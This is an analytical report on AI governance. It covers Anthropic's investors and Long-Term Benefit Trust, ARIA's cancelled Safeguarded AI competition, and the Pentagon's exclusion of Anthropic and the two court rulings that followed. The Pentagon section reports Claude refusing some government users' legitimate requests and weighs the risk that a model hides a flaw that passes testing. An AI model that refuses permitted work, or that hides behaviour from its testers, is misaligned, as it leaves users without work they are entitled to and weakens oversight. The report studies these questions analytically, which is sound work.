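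Most venture capital firms stayed away from Anthropic, and none led a funding round until 2023. Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table* recounts that some firms thought the company's unusual structure and concern with safety made it a bad investment.

At least one person turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round for the opposite reason. In an online discussion, they said they had refused to avoid adding to the risk of human extinction. They didn't want to signal that another AI laboratory was a good idea, or that its leaders would be careful enough. They also suspected that Anthropic had approached people known for worrying about AI partly to gain their implicit approval. That suspicion was similar to Hoffman's complaint about the OpenAI grant.

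This person had based their opinion on a private document in which Amodei set out his views, so they knew something that most investors did not. They thought it would be bad manners to discuss the document in public, and did not mention their refusal until about 2023. By refusing privately, they withheld their endorsement but did not warn anyone else.

Another participant thought the refusal had achieved little, because the sum was trivial compared with Anthropic's other funding and someone could always invest and say publicly that this was not an endorsement. A third replied that hardly any investors had made such a statement. That is a fair criticism of the investors as a group, but it doesn't show what one careful investor should have done in 2021, when Anthropic had far fewer potential funders.

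### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the share listing

Anthropic did not cap its early investors' profits. The data firm PitchBook puts the company's value at about $461 million in its first funding round. At the price of its share listing in November 2026, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much. New shares issued between the two will have diluted each investor's stake and reduced their gain. A cap like OpenAI's first one would still have reduced Tallinn's profit unless his stake had been diluted by about 97 percent. His actual holding is not public, as Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* notes.

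Anthropic tried to protect its mission through its board instead. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust was meant to gain power over time, and *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* (Kantrowitz, 2023) said it would "eventually" pick most of the directors.

The trust now holds a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. The share pays nothing, so the trustees don't get richer if Anthropic does. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so.

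The trust kept this right when Anthropic sold shares to the public. But the listing also gave the seven co-founders a special share, which they hold through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a majority decides, so four founders can direct its vote.

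Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says that Anthropic's strategic partners, including Google and Amazon, mostly hold shares with no ordinary votes. The rights attached to the two special shares don't depend on how much of the company the holder owns, and new shares can't dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board didn't have these protections.

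It is less clear whether the trust could win a serious dispute with the founders. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus by the commentator Zvi, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees get special shares for this kind of vote, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Zvi also considers one of the trust's seats less straightforward than the rest, which could matter a great deal because the trust's majority is only four to three.

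The employees' votes might make the arrangement more stable than OpenAI's was in 2023, since a board that fires a chief executive against the staff's wishes may be forced out within days. But the votes also make the trust weakest when the founders and employees agree and are both wrong, which is when an outside check would be most useful. This could happen if everyone at the company wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous.

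Once most of Anthropic's founders leave, their special share and the employees' special votes disappear, and Zvi expects the trust to run the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then also split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. But Zvi thinks the trust still looks more like a good general governance body than one built for AI safety, and the founders may stay for many years.

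None of this gives the early investors any special say. Tallinn's ordinary shares carry the same votes as anyone else's. Bankman-Fried has no influence, because the shares he bought went to new owners through FTX's bankruptcy. No venture firm owns more than 2 percent of Anthropic, which told investors it wanted to stop any one of them from gaining too much control. A firm with 2 percent of the publicly traded class would have about 1 percent of the general vote.

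### Influence or acceleration

Supporters of early funding argue that a sympathetic backer can shape a lab while it is still small. Critics reply that the money mostly helps the lab grow faster and makes it look safe.

There is some direct evidence that Karnofsky influenced OpenAI. One person familiar with the grant said he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. Another recalled someone at Open Philanthropy saying that the seat had led to positive changes, but that confidentiality agreements prevented her from describing them. This may well be true, but it is second-hand and comes from the funder.

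Anthropic provides better evidence for the supporters. Its first two rounds raised $704 million, much of it from people who cared about AI safety, at a time when many venture firms disliked the company's structure. This money helped the founders wait until investors wanted to buy in on Anthropic's terms. Early backers can therefore have a lasting effect without any power of their own, because their money can spare a company from having to accept less sympathetic investors. But they then rely entirely on the founders' aims. Founders of successful technology companies also often keep voting control anyway, so Anthropic's founders might have kept it with other investors.

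The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million bought a board seat that lasted about four years. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2025, over 400 times as much, and could delay the restructuring until it was satisfied. OpenAI adopted a profit cap while Karnofsky was on the board, but kept it only until investors with more money wanted it removed.

The argument that the grant sped OpenAI up is weaker. Someone who had reviewed messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have raised its next round earlier and so created its for-profit company sooner. On this view, Open Philanthropy may have slowed OpenAI down slightly. A critic responded that frontier research is partly luck and that more money pays for more attempts.

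Both could be right, because the value of an extra attempt depends on how many a laboratory can already afford. Suppose each attempt costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of a breakthrough. An extra $30 million would give a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of at least one breakthrough, but would raise the chance only from about 87 to 90 percent for a laboratory that already had $200 million. OpenAI in 2017 was more like the second laboratory, if its backers honoured their pledges.

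By the same reasoning, Tallinn's money probably did more to speed up Anthropic, which had no product and few other offers. A funder has the most bargaining power when the recipient can't easily get the money elsewhere, which is also when the money speeds the recipient up most. A funder who wants influence over a laboratory without speeding it up has to offer something else it values, such as good advice or a good name. Hoffman objected to lending a good name.

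We can't know what OpenAI would have done if someone else had taken Karnofsky's board seat in 2017. He may have prevented decisions that outsiders never heard about, or he may have had no effect on what the other directors did. It is even harder to guess what would have happened to Anthropic without Tallinn and the other early backers. Its founders might have gone to venture firms and accepted a conventional board, or they might have given up and taken jobs at other laboratories. If they had given up, OpenAI would have had one fewer strong competitor, which could have led it to slow down or given it less reason to compete on safety.

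## ARIA's search for one organisation to build Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, tried to settle questions of control before it paid for any research, whereas Open Philanthropy funded an existing laboratory and tried to influence it from a seat on the board. In 2025 ARIA offered £18m, through a competition, to a single non-profit organisation, which most applicants would have had to create. It cancelled the competition before choosing a winner.

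The money was part of Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA divided the programme into three areas. Technical Area 1 covered tools for describing real systems mathematically, Technical Area 2 covered the machine learning, and Technical Area 3 covered uses in particular industries.

### What ARIA wanted

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals that opened the competition in April, sets four technical objectives for Technical Area 2. For an electricity grid, they would fit together like this:

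1. AI assistants help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safety, such as a limit on the chance of a blackout.
2. Other AI components work out what follows from the model, quickly enough to be useful.
3. An AI system looks for evidence, ideally a proof that a separate program can check, that a proposed plan stays within the limit.
4. Training produces a controller that runs the grid well and safely, with a more cautious backup that takes over if verification fails.

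The most advanced AI in this scheme would be unsafe to release. It would work inside a secure facility, and only narrower products such as the grid controller would leave. ARIA expected the host organisation to fine-tune copies of an existing frontier model for the different jobs, rather than train this AI from scratch.

ARIA expected that, if the research succeeded, the results would carry substantial risks of misuse. An AI that can work out how to keep a grid stable could presumably help someone bring it down. The host would have to decide who could use the system, what to publish and whether to share the weights, and a leak would be irreversible. Alongside technical ability, ARIA therefore made governance and security a central criterion, and it asked the host to improve on the best existing standards for both. It admitted that it didn't know the best governance structure and wanted applicants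 to propose one.

### Paying teams to write proposals

ARIA began the search with its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), which invited individuals who might help found the organisation and companies that might start an affiliate. It described a non-profit whose board would have the "sole mission" of making sure that decisions about the technology served humanity. The organisation would also need money from another source before the programme ended.

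ARIA may have considered being less strict. A later version, *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, omitted the requirement that the host be a non-profit, left outside funding off the list of expected features and called public benefit the board's "key mission" rather than its sole one. The April 2025 call restored the non-profit requirement, made public benefit the sole mission again, and required applicants to arrange the outside funding before the award.

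The first phase offered a total of about £1m to as many as five teams, each with one or two people working on a full proposal for 3.5 months. Applicants had four weeks to submit four pages. ARIA also let the winners spend the money on legal advice about setting up an organisation, and offered them at least two 90-minute meetings with David Dalrymple, the programme director, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and the programme's scientific director.

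ARIA said this phase would help more teams write a thorough proposal and reduce the risk of the £18m award. The phase was a cheap staged check, costing less than 6 percent of the main award. It also let ARIA see how the teams responded to criticism over several months, which it couldn't have learned from a written application.

ARIA reserved the right to pass general ideas about governance from one team to the others. This was a sensible way to find the best structure, but it made the proposals less useful for judging the people who wrote them, because a team with a good answer might have got it from a competitor.

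The second phase opened on 25 June 2025 with a deadline of 1 October, and teams that had missed the first phase could still apply. The winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had warned in April that it might fund nobody if it wasn't confident enough in any of the teams.

### What the conditions tested

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for the second phase, barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly. ARIA said this was because it didn't expect either to meet its standards for governance and security. A rule like this takes almost no effort to enforce, but it excludes careful companies along with careless ones.

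Founders of a non-profit can't get rich from shares in it, so the rule will probably put off anyone who mainly wants money. Willingness to apply under it is therefore better evidence of a candidate's aims than a mission statement. But the rule also turns away start-ups that need venture capital, and it makes hiring harder, because commercial rivals can offer engineers shares.

A company or university could still take part by creating an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The parent could fund the affiliate, license technology to it, and share its brand and staff. Requiring a separate affiliate tested whether a parent would give up formal control, and would have deterred a company that wanted to keep the technology for itself. It was a weaker test of whether the parent would give up practical control, because a parent that supplied the staff and the underlying model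 could stop the work by withdrawing them, whatever the affiliate's board decided. The call also set no limit on how many people could sit on both boards.

Applicants needed evidence that other funders had promised at least £3.6m (20 percent of ARIA's award) if ARIA chose the applicant. Such a promise shows that the funder takes the team seriously. It isn't strong evidence that the funder has checked the team carefully, because the funder pays nothing unless ARIA chooses the team. The funder might rely on ARIA's checks while ARIA takes some reassurance from the funder's promise. The requirement favoured teams with a rich parent organisation or contacts among philanthropists, and it would have excluded good researchers who had neither.

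ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for nine questions about the organisation and up to 10 for five technical questions. The whole proposal could not exceed 50 pages, so an applicant who used both allowances would have had no room to describe the team. The call listed technical ability first among its criteria and gave no weights, so the page limits don't show how much governance counted relative to science.

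The organisational questions covered how the host would choose and replace board members, how it would pay for computing power without compromising its governance, and how staff incentives would fit the mission. A small technical team might have had little to say about these, or might have seen them as a distraction from research. A team with a skilled lawyer could have written better answers than a team with better intentions, so long answers can't prove good aims. Answers are more useful when they contain specific commitments that the buyer can put into the grant agreement, such as who can remove a director.

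ARIA also asked applicants how they would make features such as non-profit status "immutable" as far as possible, and OpenAI's plans to restructure were an obvious reason to ask. It also asked how the host would stop its inventions from ending up elsewhere through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. A team that hoped to turn the work into an ordinary company later would have found these questions hard to answer. But permanence is a problem for an honest team too, because nobody knew in 2025 what the organisation would need in ten years, and rules that stop founders from weakening its structure also make it harder for them to fix.

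ARIA also demanded "world-class cybersecurity". An established AI company could cite its security record, but a new organisation had only a plan to offer. ARIA could get firmer evidence of technical talent, because it encouraged applicants to include letters from people who had agreed to join if the team won.

These conditions favoured different kinds of candidate. New founders with no commercial parent could most easily show that they would put the mission first. An affiliate of a leading AI company could more easily have met the conditions on outside money, security record and access to a frontier model. ARIA wanted an organisation with both sets of advantages, and there may have been very few.

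### The teams and the cancellation

ARIA said in its June call that it had funded "a handful of teams" in the first phase. Its page of past and present funding calls, *Safeguarded AI*, gives only the original limit of five. Neither source names the teams, so we can't tell from them whether the money went to new founders, academics or affiliates of AI companies.

ARIA named six teams it funded to work on the social and institutional side of the programme. One of them, at the Centre for Future Generations, studied governance models for organisations doing advanced AI research, according to ARIA's list of funded projects, *Safeguarded AI*. That team belonged to Technical Area 1, so its grant was separate from the competition to host Technical Area 2.

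ARIA stopped the competition close to the October deadline. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, were consistent with this. He now expected that many of the capabilities Technical Area 2 was meant to develop would arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than it had at the start.

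Dalrymple told two colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not choose nobody. One of them, the chief technology officer, suggested stopping immediately. Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible so late in the process, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA had also mentioned in its April call that it might choose nobody, but that was in case no team was good enough. By the autumn, Dalrymple doubted that the job was worth £18m even with a good team.

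The cancellation was harder on the applicants than on ARIA. The first-phase teams had a grant for their work, but others may have paid their own costs to write dozens of pages, recruit staff and find £3.6m. A buyer that asks candidates to prove their long-term commitment also has to convince them that it is committed. Good candidates may be less willing to prepare such an elaborate bid next time, although continuing with a competition that ARIA no longer believed in would have wasted more of their time.

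The £18m went to Technical Area 1, to build a broader set of tools more quickly. Nora Ammann, who had taken part in the decision and later succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, attributes the move to faster AI progress in the revised programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. She also writes that timely international agreement on using verified "gatekeeper" systems had become less likely, but gives this as the reason for the programme's new focus on making society more resilient, not for the cancellation.

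### Several builders and a separate attacker

ARIA's next large call concerned cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20m for teams to build important software, such as the programs that control remote access to a power company's network, and to prove mathematically that it was secure. A separate Red Team would attack whatever these "Blue Teams" built.

| | 2025 host | 2026 Blue Teams | 2026 Red Team |
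|---|---|---|---|
| Awards planned | 1 | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Size of each | £18m | About £2.5m–£3.5m | About £2m–£3m |
| Who could apply | Non-profits, including affiliates of companies and universities | Start-ups, industry, academia and non-profits | The same range, but not a team chosen as a Blue Team |
| Longest proposal | 50 pages | 5 pages | 3 pages |
| Agreement | Grant | Research grant | Service contract |

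The work runs in eight-week cycles. The Blue Teams spend six weeks building and proving a piece of software, and the Red Team attacks it in the seventh. In the eighth, the builders study the results and agree a new target with ARIA. ARIA therefore learns within two months how well each team's work withstands attack, whereas under the 2025 plan it would have relied on light quarterly reports from one organisation.

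Proofs also reduce how much ARIA needs to know about the builders. They used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small program can check the result. If that program works, a proof it accepts is equally reliable no matter who or what found it, even if the team was careless.

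A proof shows only that the software meets its specification, which may leave out a way for an attacker to get in. ARIA therefore requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and the Red Team can watch the builders throughout each cycle. This openness reverses the secrecy planned for 2025. Publication would have been dangerous for a system with serious potential for misuse, but it makes sense for defensive software because it lets outsiders check the software.

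Separating builders from attackers follows Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. The Red Team's payments depend on milestones in each cycle, so it doesn't need to find a flaw to get paid and has no reason to exaggerate one. But a single Red Team tests all the projects, so if it doesn't know about a kind of attack, every project could have the same weakness, much as the mistakes in Irregular's tests affected several AI developers.

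ARIA's concern about ownership also changed in the new terms. In 2025 it wanted to stop the host's inventions from leaving the organisation. The 2026 terms let the team keep its software, but if the team has taken no steps towards using it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require the team to release the software openly.

ARIA planned to start work about 15 weeks after publishing the call, roughly the length of the earlier competition's first phase. By late November 2026 it was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22m, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. That was somewhat more than it had planned, and it was still accepting proposals from Blue Teams. The projects can run until the end of November 2027, so it is too early to say whether this approach has worked better.

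### Strict conditions or faster models

ARIA attributes the cancellation to faster progress in AI. In the interview, Dalrymple didn't complain about the applicants or suggest that the non-profit rule had put good teams off. The conditions may still have contributed, but that is an inference.

ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of Technical Area 3, which covers uses in industry, and again cited the pace of progress. This is one reason to believe its explanation. Technical Area 3 apparently had no ban on for-profit hosts, since a start-up called HASH leads a project there on pharmaceutical supply chains. If the trust conditions had been the main problem, ARIA would have had less reason to change its plans for that area.

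The earlier example of developers A and B shows how a buyer can hire nobody even if the candidates are no worse than before. Suppose the loss from a breach is ten times the value of a success, which makes the careful developer B the better choice. Frontier models then improve so much that a success is worth only a quarter of what it was. If the possible loss hasn't changed, it is now 40 times the value of a success, and the buyer should hire neither developer.

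The evidence that the conditions were too strict is weaker. When the first-phase teams should have been finishing their proposals, Dalrymple expected to choose nobody. An outstanding team might have made it harder for him to stop. But his stated reason was that the work was becoming less valuable, and he may have thought highly of every team.

ARIA dropped the non-profit rule in 2026, which is also suggestive, but by then it was funding something different. It was no longer paying anyone to build a secret and dangerous system, so it needed less assurance about who would control one.

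The conditions may have mattered more because they took time. Nearly 14 months passed between the first request for interest and the final deadline, and the two phases took up the last six. A team that had started in late 2024 might have produced something useful before general models caught up. But ARIA would then have committed £18m to work it came to value much less. ARIA spent about £1m in grants on the slower process, which also took up applicants' time but left ARIA free to change its mind.

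The capabilities that Dalrymple expected to arrive anyway would come mostly from commercial AI developers, which ARIA's rules had kept from hosting the work directly. Those developers also had far more money, and an £18m for-profit start-up would probably have struggled to stay ahead of them too. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what ARIA lost by imposing its trust conditions. That would require comparing the non-profit teams that applied with the teams that would have applied under looser rules and with the same budget. ARIA could help by publishing how many teams applied, how many had found the £3.6m and what its reviewers thought of any proposals they read.

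The case for strict conditions may also have weakened. When ARIA changed its plans for Technical Area 3, it said that progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available. If people can get similar capabilities elsewhere, restricting access to one organisation's version prevents less harm. ARIA hasn't given this as a reason for cancelling the competition, but it would make elaborate governance harder to justify, even if that governance didn't reduce capability.

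## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

ARIA looked for an organisation that would keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, worried instead that Anthropic might withhold technology that the military was entitled to use. The department accepted that Anthropic was capable and had cleared it to work with secrets, but doubted that the company was willing to keep serving it.

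### A contract and two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through platforms run by other contractors. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes most of what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

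The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

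Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses", under which a supplier may not forbid any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the term into every contract for AI services.

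Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the refusal on surveillance by arguing that existing law wasn't written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He objected to autonomous weapons because, he said, Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them. Better models could eventually remove the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance would largely remain until Congress changed the law.

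Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

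The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic received the notices the following day.

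That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that justified calling the company a national security threat.

### Who decides the unlisted cases

The underlying dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over who would decide hard cases as they arose, since no contract could have listed everything the military might want Claude to do over two years. For example, a drone might lose contact with its operator, leaving Claude to decide whether to continue an attack that a person approved ten minutes earlier. Or analysts might look for one suspect in a commercial database that holds the movements of three million Americans. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the first case is autonomous warfare and whether the second is mass surveillance.

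The "all lawful uses" term lets the buyer decide which uses are allowed. The law still limits the buyer, but government lawyers are usually the first to interpret it, and often nobody outside the government sees their reasoning. A contract that bans certain uses gives the supplier a say, unless it names someone else to settle disagreements.

Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had described an arrangement in which the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. In his memo, Michael called this a demand for an "approval role" in operations, while Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions are fair. Considering exceptions is more flexible than refusing them all, but a commander under attack has no time to persuade a company to grant one.

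Anthropic had much less control than this suggests. It couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it couldn't alter or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The two bans were only promises in a contract, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have found out if an officer had broken one.

The Pentagon controlled its current operations, but Anthropic could still influence later ones by training the next version of Claude differently or declining to supply it.

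The contract could have given the decision to someone else, for example by letting commanders act first and having a panel with security clearances review disputed uses afterwards. That would work reasonably well for a surveillance programme, which the panel could stop after a week, but it would do little about a mistaken air strike.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. A company has 60 days to challenge a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The case under 10 U.S.C. 3252 went to Judge Lin in San Francisco.

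| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: upheld, 2 to 1 |

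On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the designation before her, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. The D.C. Circuit, however, declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), but it was reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. It weighed that concern against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

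These orders left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies. MeriTalk explained in April that defence contractors couldn't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it for other customers.

### Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in defence systems. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why. In Lin's view, a company doesn't become an adversary of the United States by being stubborn in a negotiation, even if this makes the Pentagon doubt its trustworthiness.

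She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic began behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk.

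The Pentagon's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that this was impossible, and the Pentagon didn't contradict that evidence. By the summer the Pentagon was arguing instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do this, and that the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before deciding whether to install it.

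Testing is a limited safeguard because testers can try only the situations they think of. A model that misbehaved only in rare circumstances might pass. But the Pentagon gave the court no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and tests of any model that replaced Claude would have the same weakness.

The government's conduct made it harder to believe that it feared sabotage. Before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude. Michael kept negotiating afterwards, and in April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model that is good at finding flaws in software. These actions are much easier to explain if officials thought Anthropic was capable but unwilling to do everything they asked than if they thought it might secretly tamper with its models, since they would be unlikely to want to force a suspected saboteur to supply more software.

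The Pentagon's case against Anthropic confused two of the three ways a buyer can trust a developer. Its complaint was about Anthropic's willingness to serve, but section 3252 deals with security. To use that law, the Pentagon had to argue that a company which openly refused two uses might secretly sabotage others.

### The D.C. Circuit's reading

Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, didn't require the Pentagon to prove that Anthropic was hostile. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it not to do certain things. The National Law Review explains that, in the majority's view, the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of motive.

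MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describe the evidence that the majority relied on:

- Restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested.
- A dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure what to expect.
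- Anthropic trained the model and could supply updated versions, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a version already in use.

Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

The government's main example in Lin's case came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the military's version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The incident shows that Anthropic's training can lead Claude to refuse a government user's requests, but not that Claude Gov was likely to do so.

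The record in Lin's case seems to describe the same operation as the second piece of evidence. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in that operation while talking to another software company. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, and nobody showed that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. But a military planner who heard about the conversation might well have wondered whether Anthropic would object next time.

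The third is the most convincing. A military that builds its systems around Claude will eventually need new versions, and only Anthropic can train them. The Pentagon can test each new version and refuse to install it, but then it keeps an old model that gradually becomes less useful than its opponents' models.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly built safety limits into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

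Her warning is hard to dismiss, because nearly every supplier decides what its product will and won't do. A company that sells the military a drone with an altitude limit has also shaped how the drone operates. The majority's reading would need a further restriction to keep the law from covering ordinary product design. The requirement that exclusion be necessary for national security might provide one, but only if courts are willing to question the secretary's judgement of necessity.

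The difference between the two laws explains how the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. The courts may have differed on motive partly because Lin was also reviewing the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Those measures look much more like punishment than a decision to keep one company's software out of military systems does.

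### The option of simply not buying

Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. Lin's rulings left it free to end its contracts and switch suppliers, as long as it followed the normal rules. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

This mattered because Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available before he could exclude Anthropic. Lin found that he had merely stated this conclusion. Neither Michael's memo nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed any alternative, although section 3252 requires him to explain in the letters which alternatives he considered and why they wouldn't work.

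The Pentagon's best answer was that ending its own contract wouldn't remove Claude from other contractors' products. This was a real problem, because much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies. But Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin pointed out that ordinary purchasing rules already cover risky subcontractors. Hegseth's January order might also have solved much of the problem. If every contract for AI services has to allow all lawful uses, a contractor can't easily supply a model whose maker forbids two of them.

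The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on this point too. Anthropic argued that an immediate designation wasn't the only reasonable option under section 4713, and the majority rejected the argument.

The Pentagon had skipped several steps as well. Its own regulations for section 3252 required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it instead. He finished the four-page memo on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He was also still negotiating with Anthropic, so he had a personal stake in the dispute.

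Anthropic had no chance to respond before the designation. Lin considered this a serious fault because the memo's main technical claim was wrong, and Anthropic could easily have corrected it. Section 4713 allows a shorter procedure when national security is urgently at stake, and Hegseth had declared that it was. The D.C. Circuit's majority treated any shortcomings as harmless because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes that phrase from Anthropic's later petition, which quotes the ruling.

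The majority was probably right that the missing step wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision, which he had called final on February 27. But this is a poor reason to excuse the omission. An official who decides before seeing the evidence can always make that argument, and decisions made that way most need a second look.

### When a refusal matters

The Pentagon's case is strongest when lives depend on a quick response. A commander has to know that a system will work. If a supplier trains the product and has firm views about how the military should use it, nobody outside the company can be certain when those views will affect the product's behavior. If suppliers could set limits, the Pentagon would also face a separate set from each one. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made a constitutional argument in April, saying that control of the military belongs to the president and the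 department, "not a tech company".

A hypothetical example shows how much a few refusals could matter. Suppose Claude refuses 10 out of 1,000 tasks and does 95 percent of the others correctly, while a rival's model attempts all 1,000 and gets 90 percent right. Claude gets about 50 more right on the 990 tasks that both attempt, but the rival's model gets 9 right out of the 10 that Claude refuses.

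If the Pentagon can use only one model, it should choose the rival when each of the 10 tasks Claude will refuse is worth more than 5.5 ordinary ones. Intercepting a missile could easily be worth far more than that. But if the Pentagon knows in advance which tasks Claude will refuse, it can give those to the rival and the rest to Claude, and do better than with either model alone.

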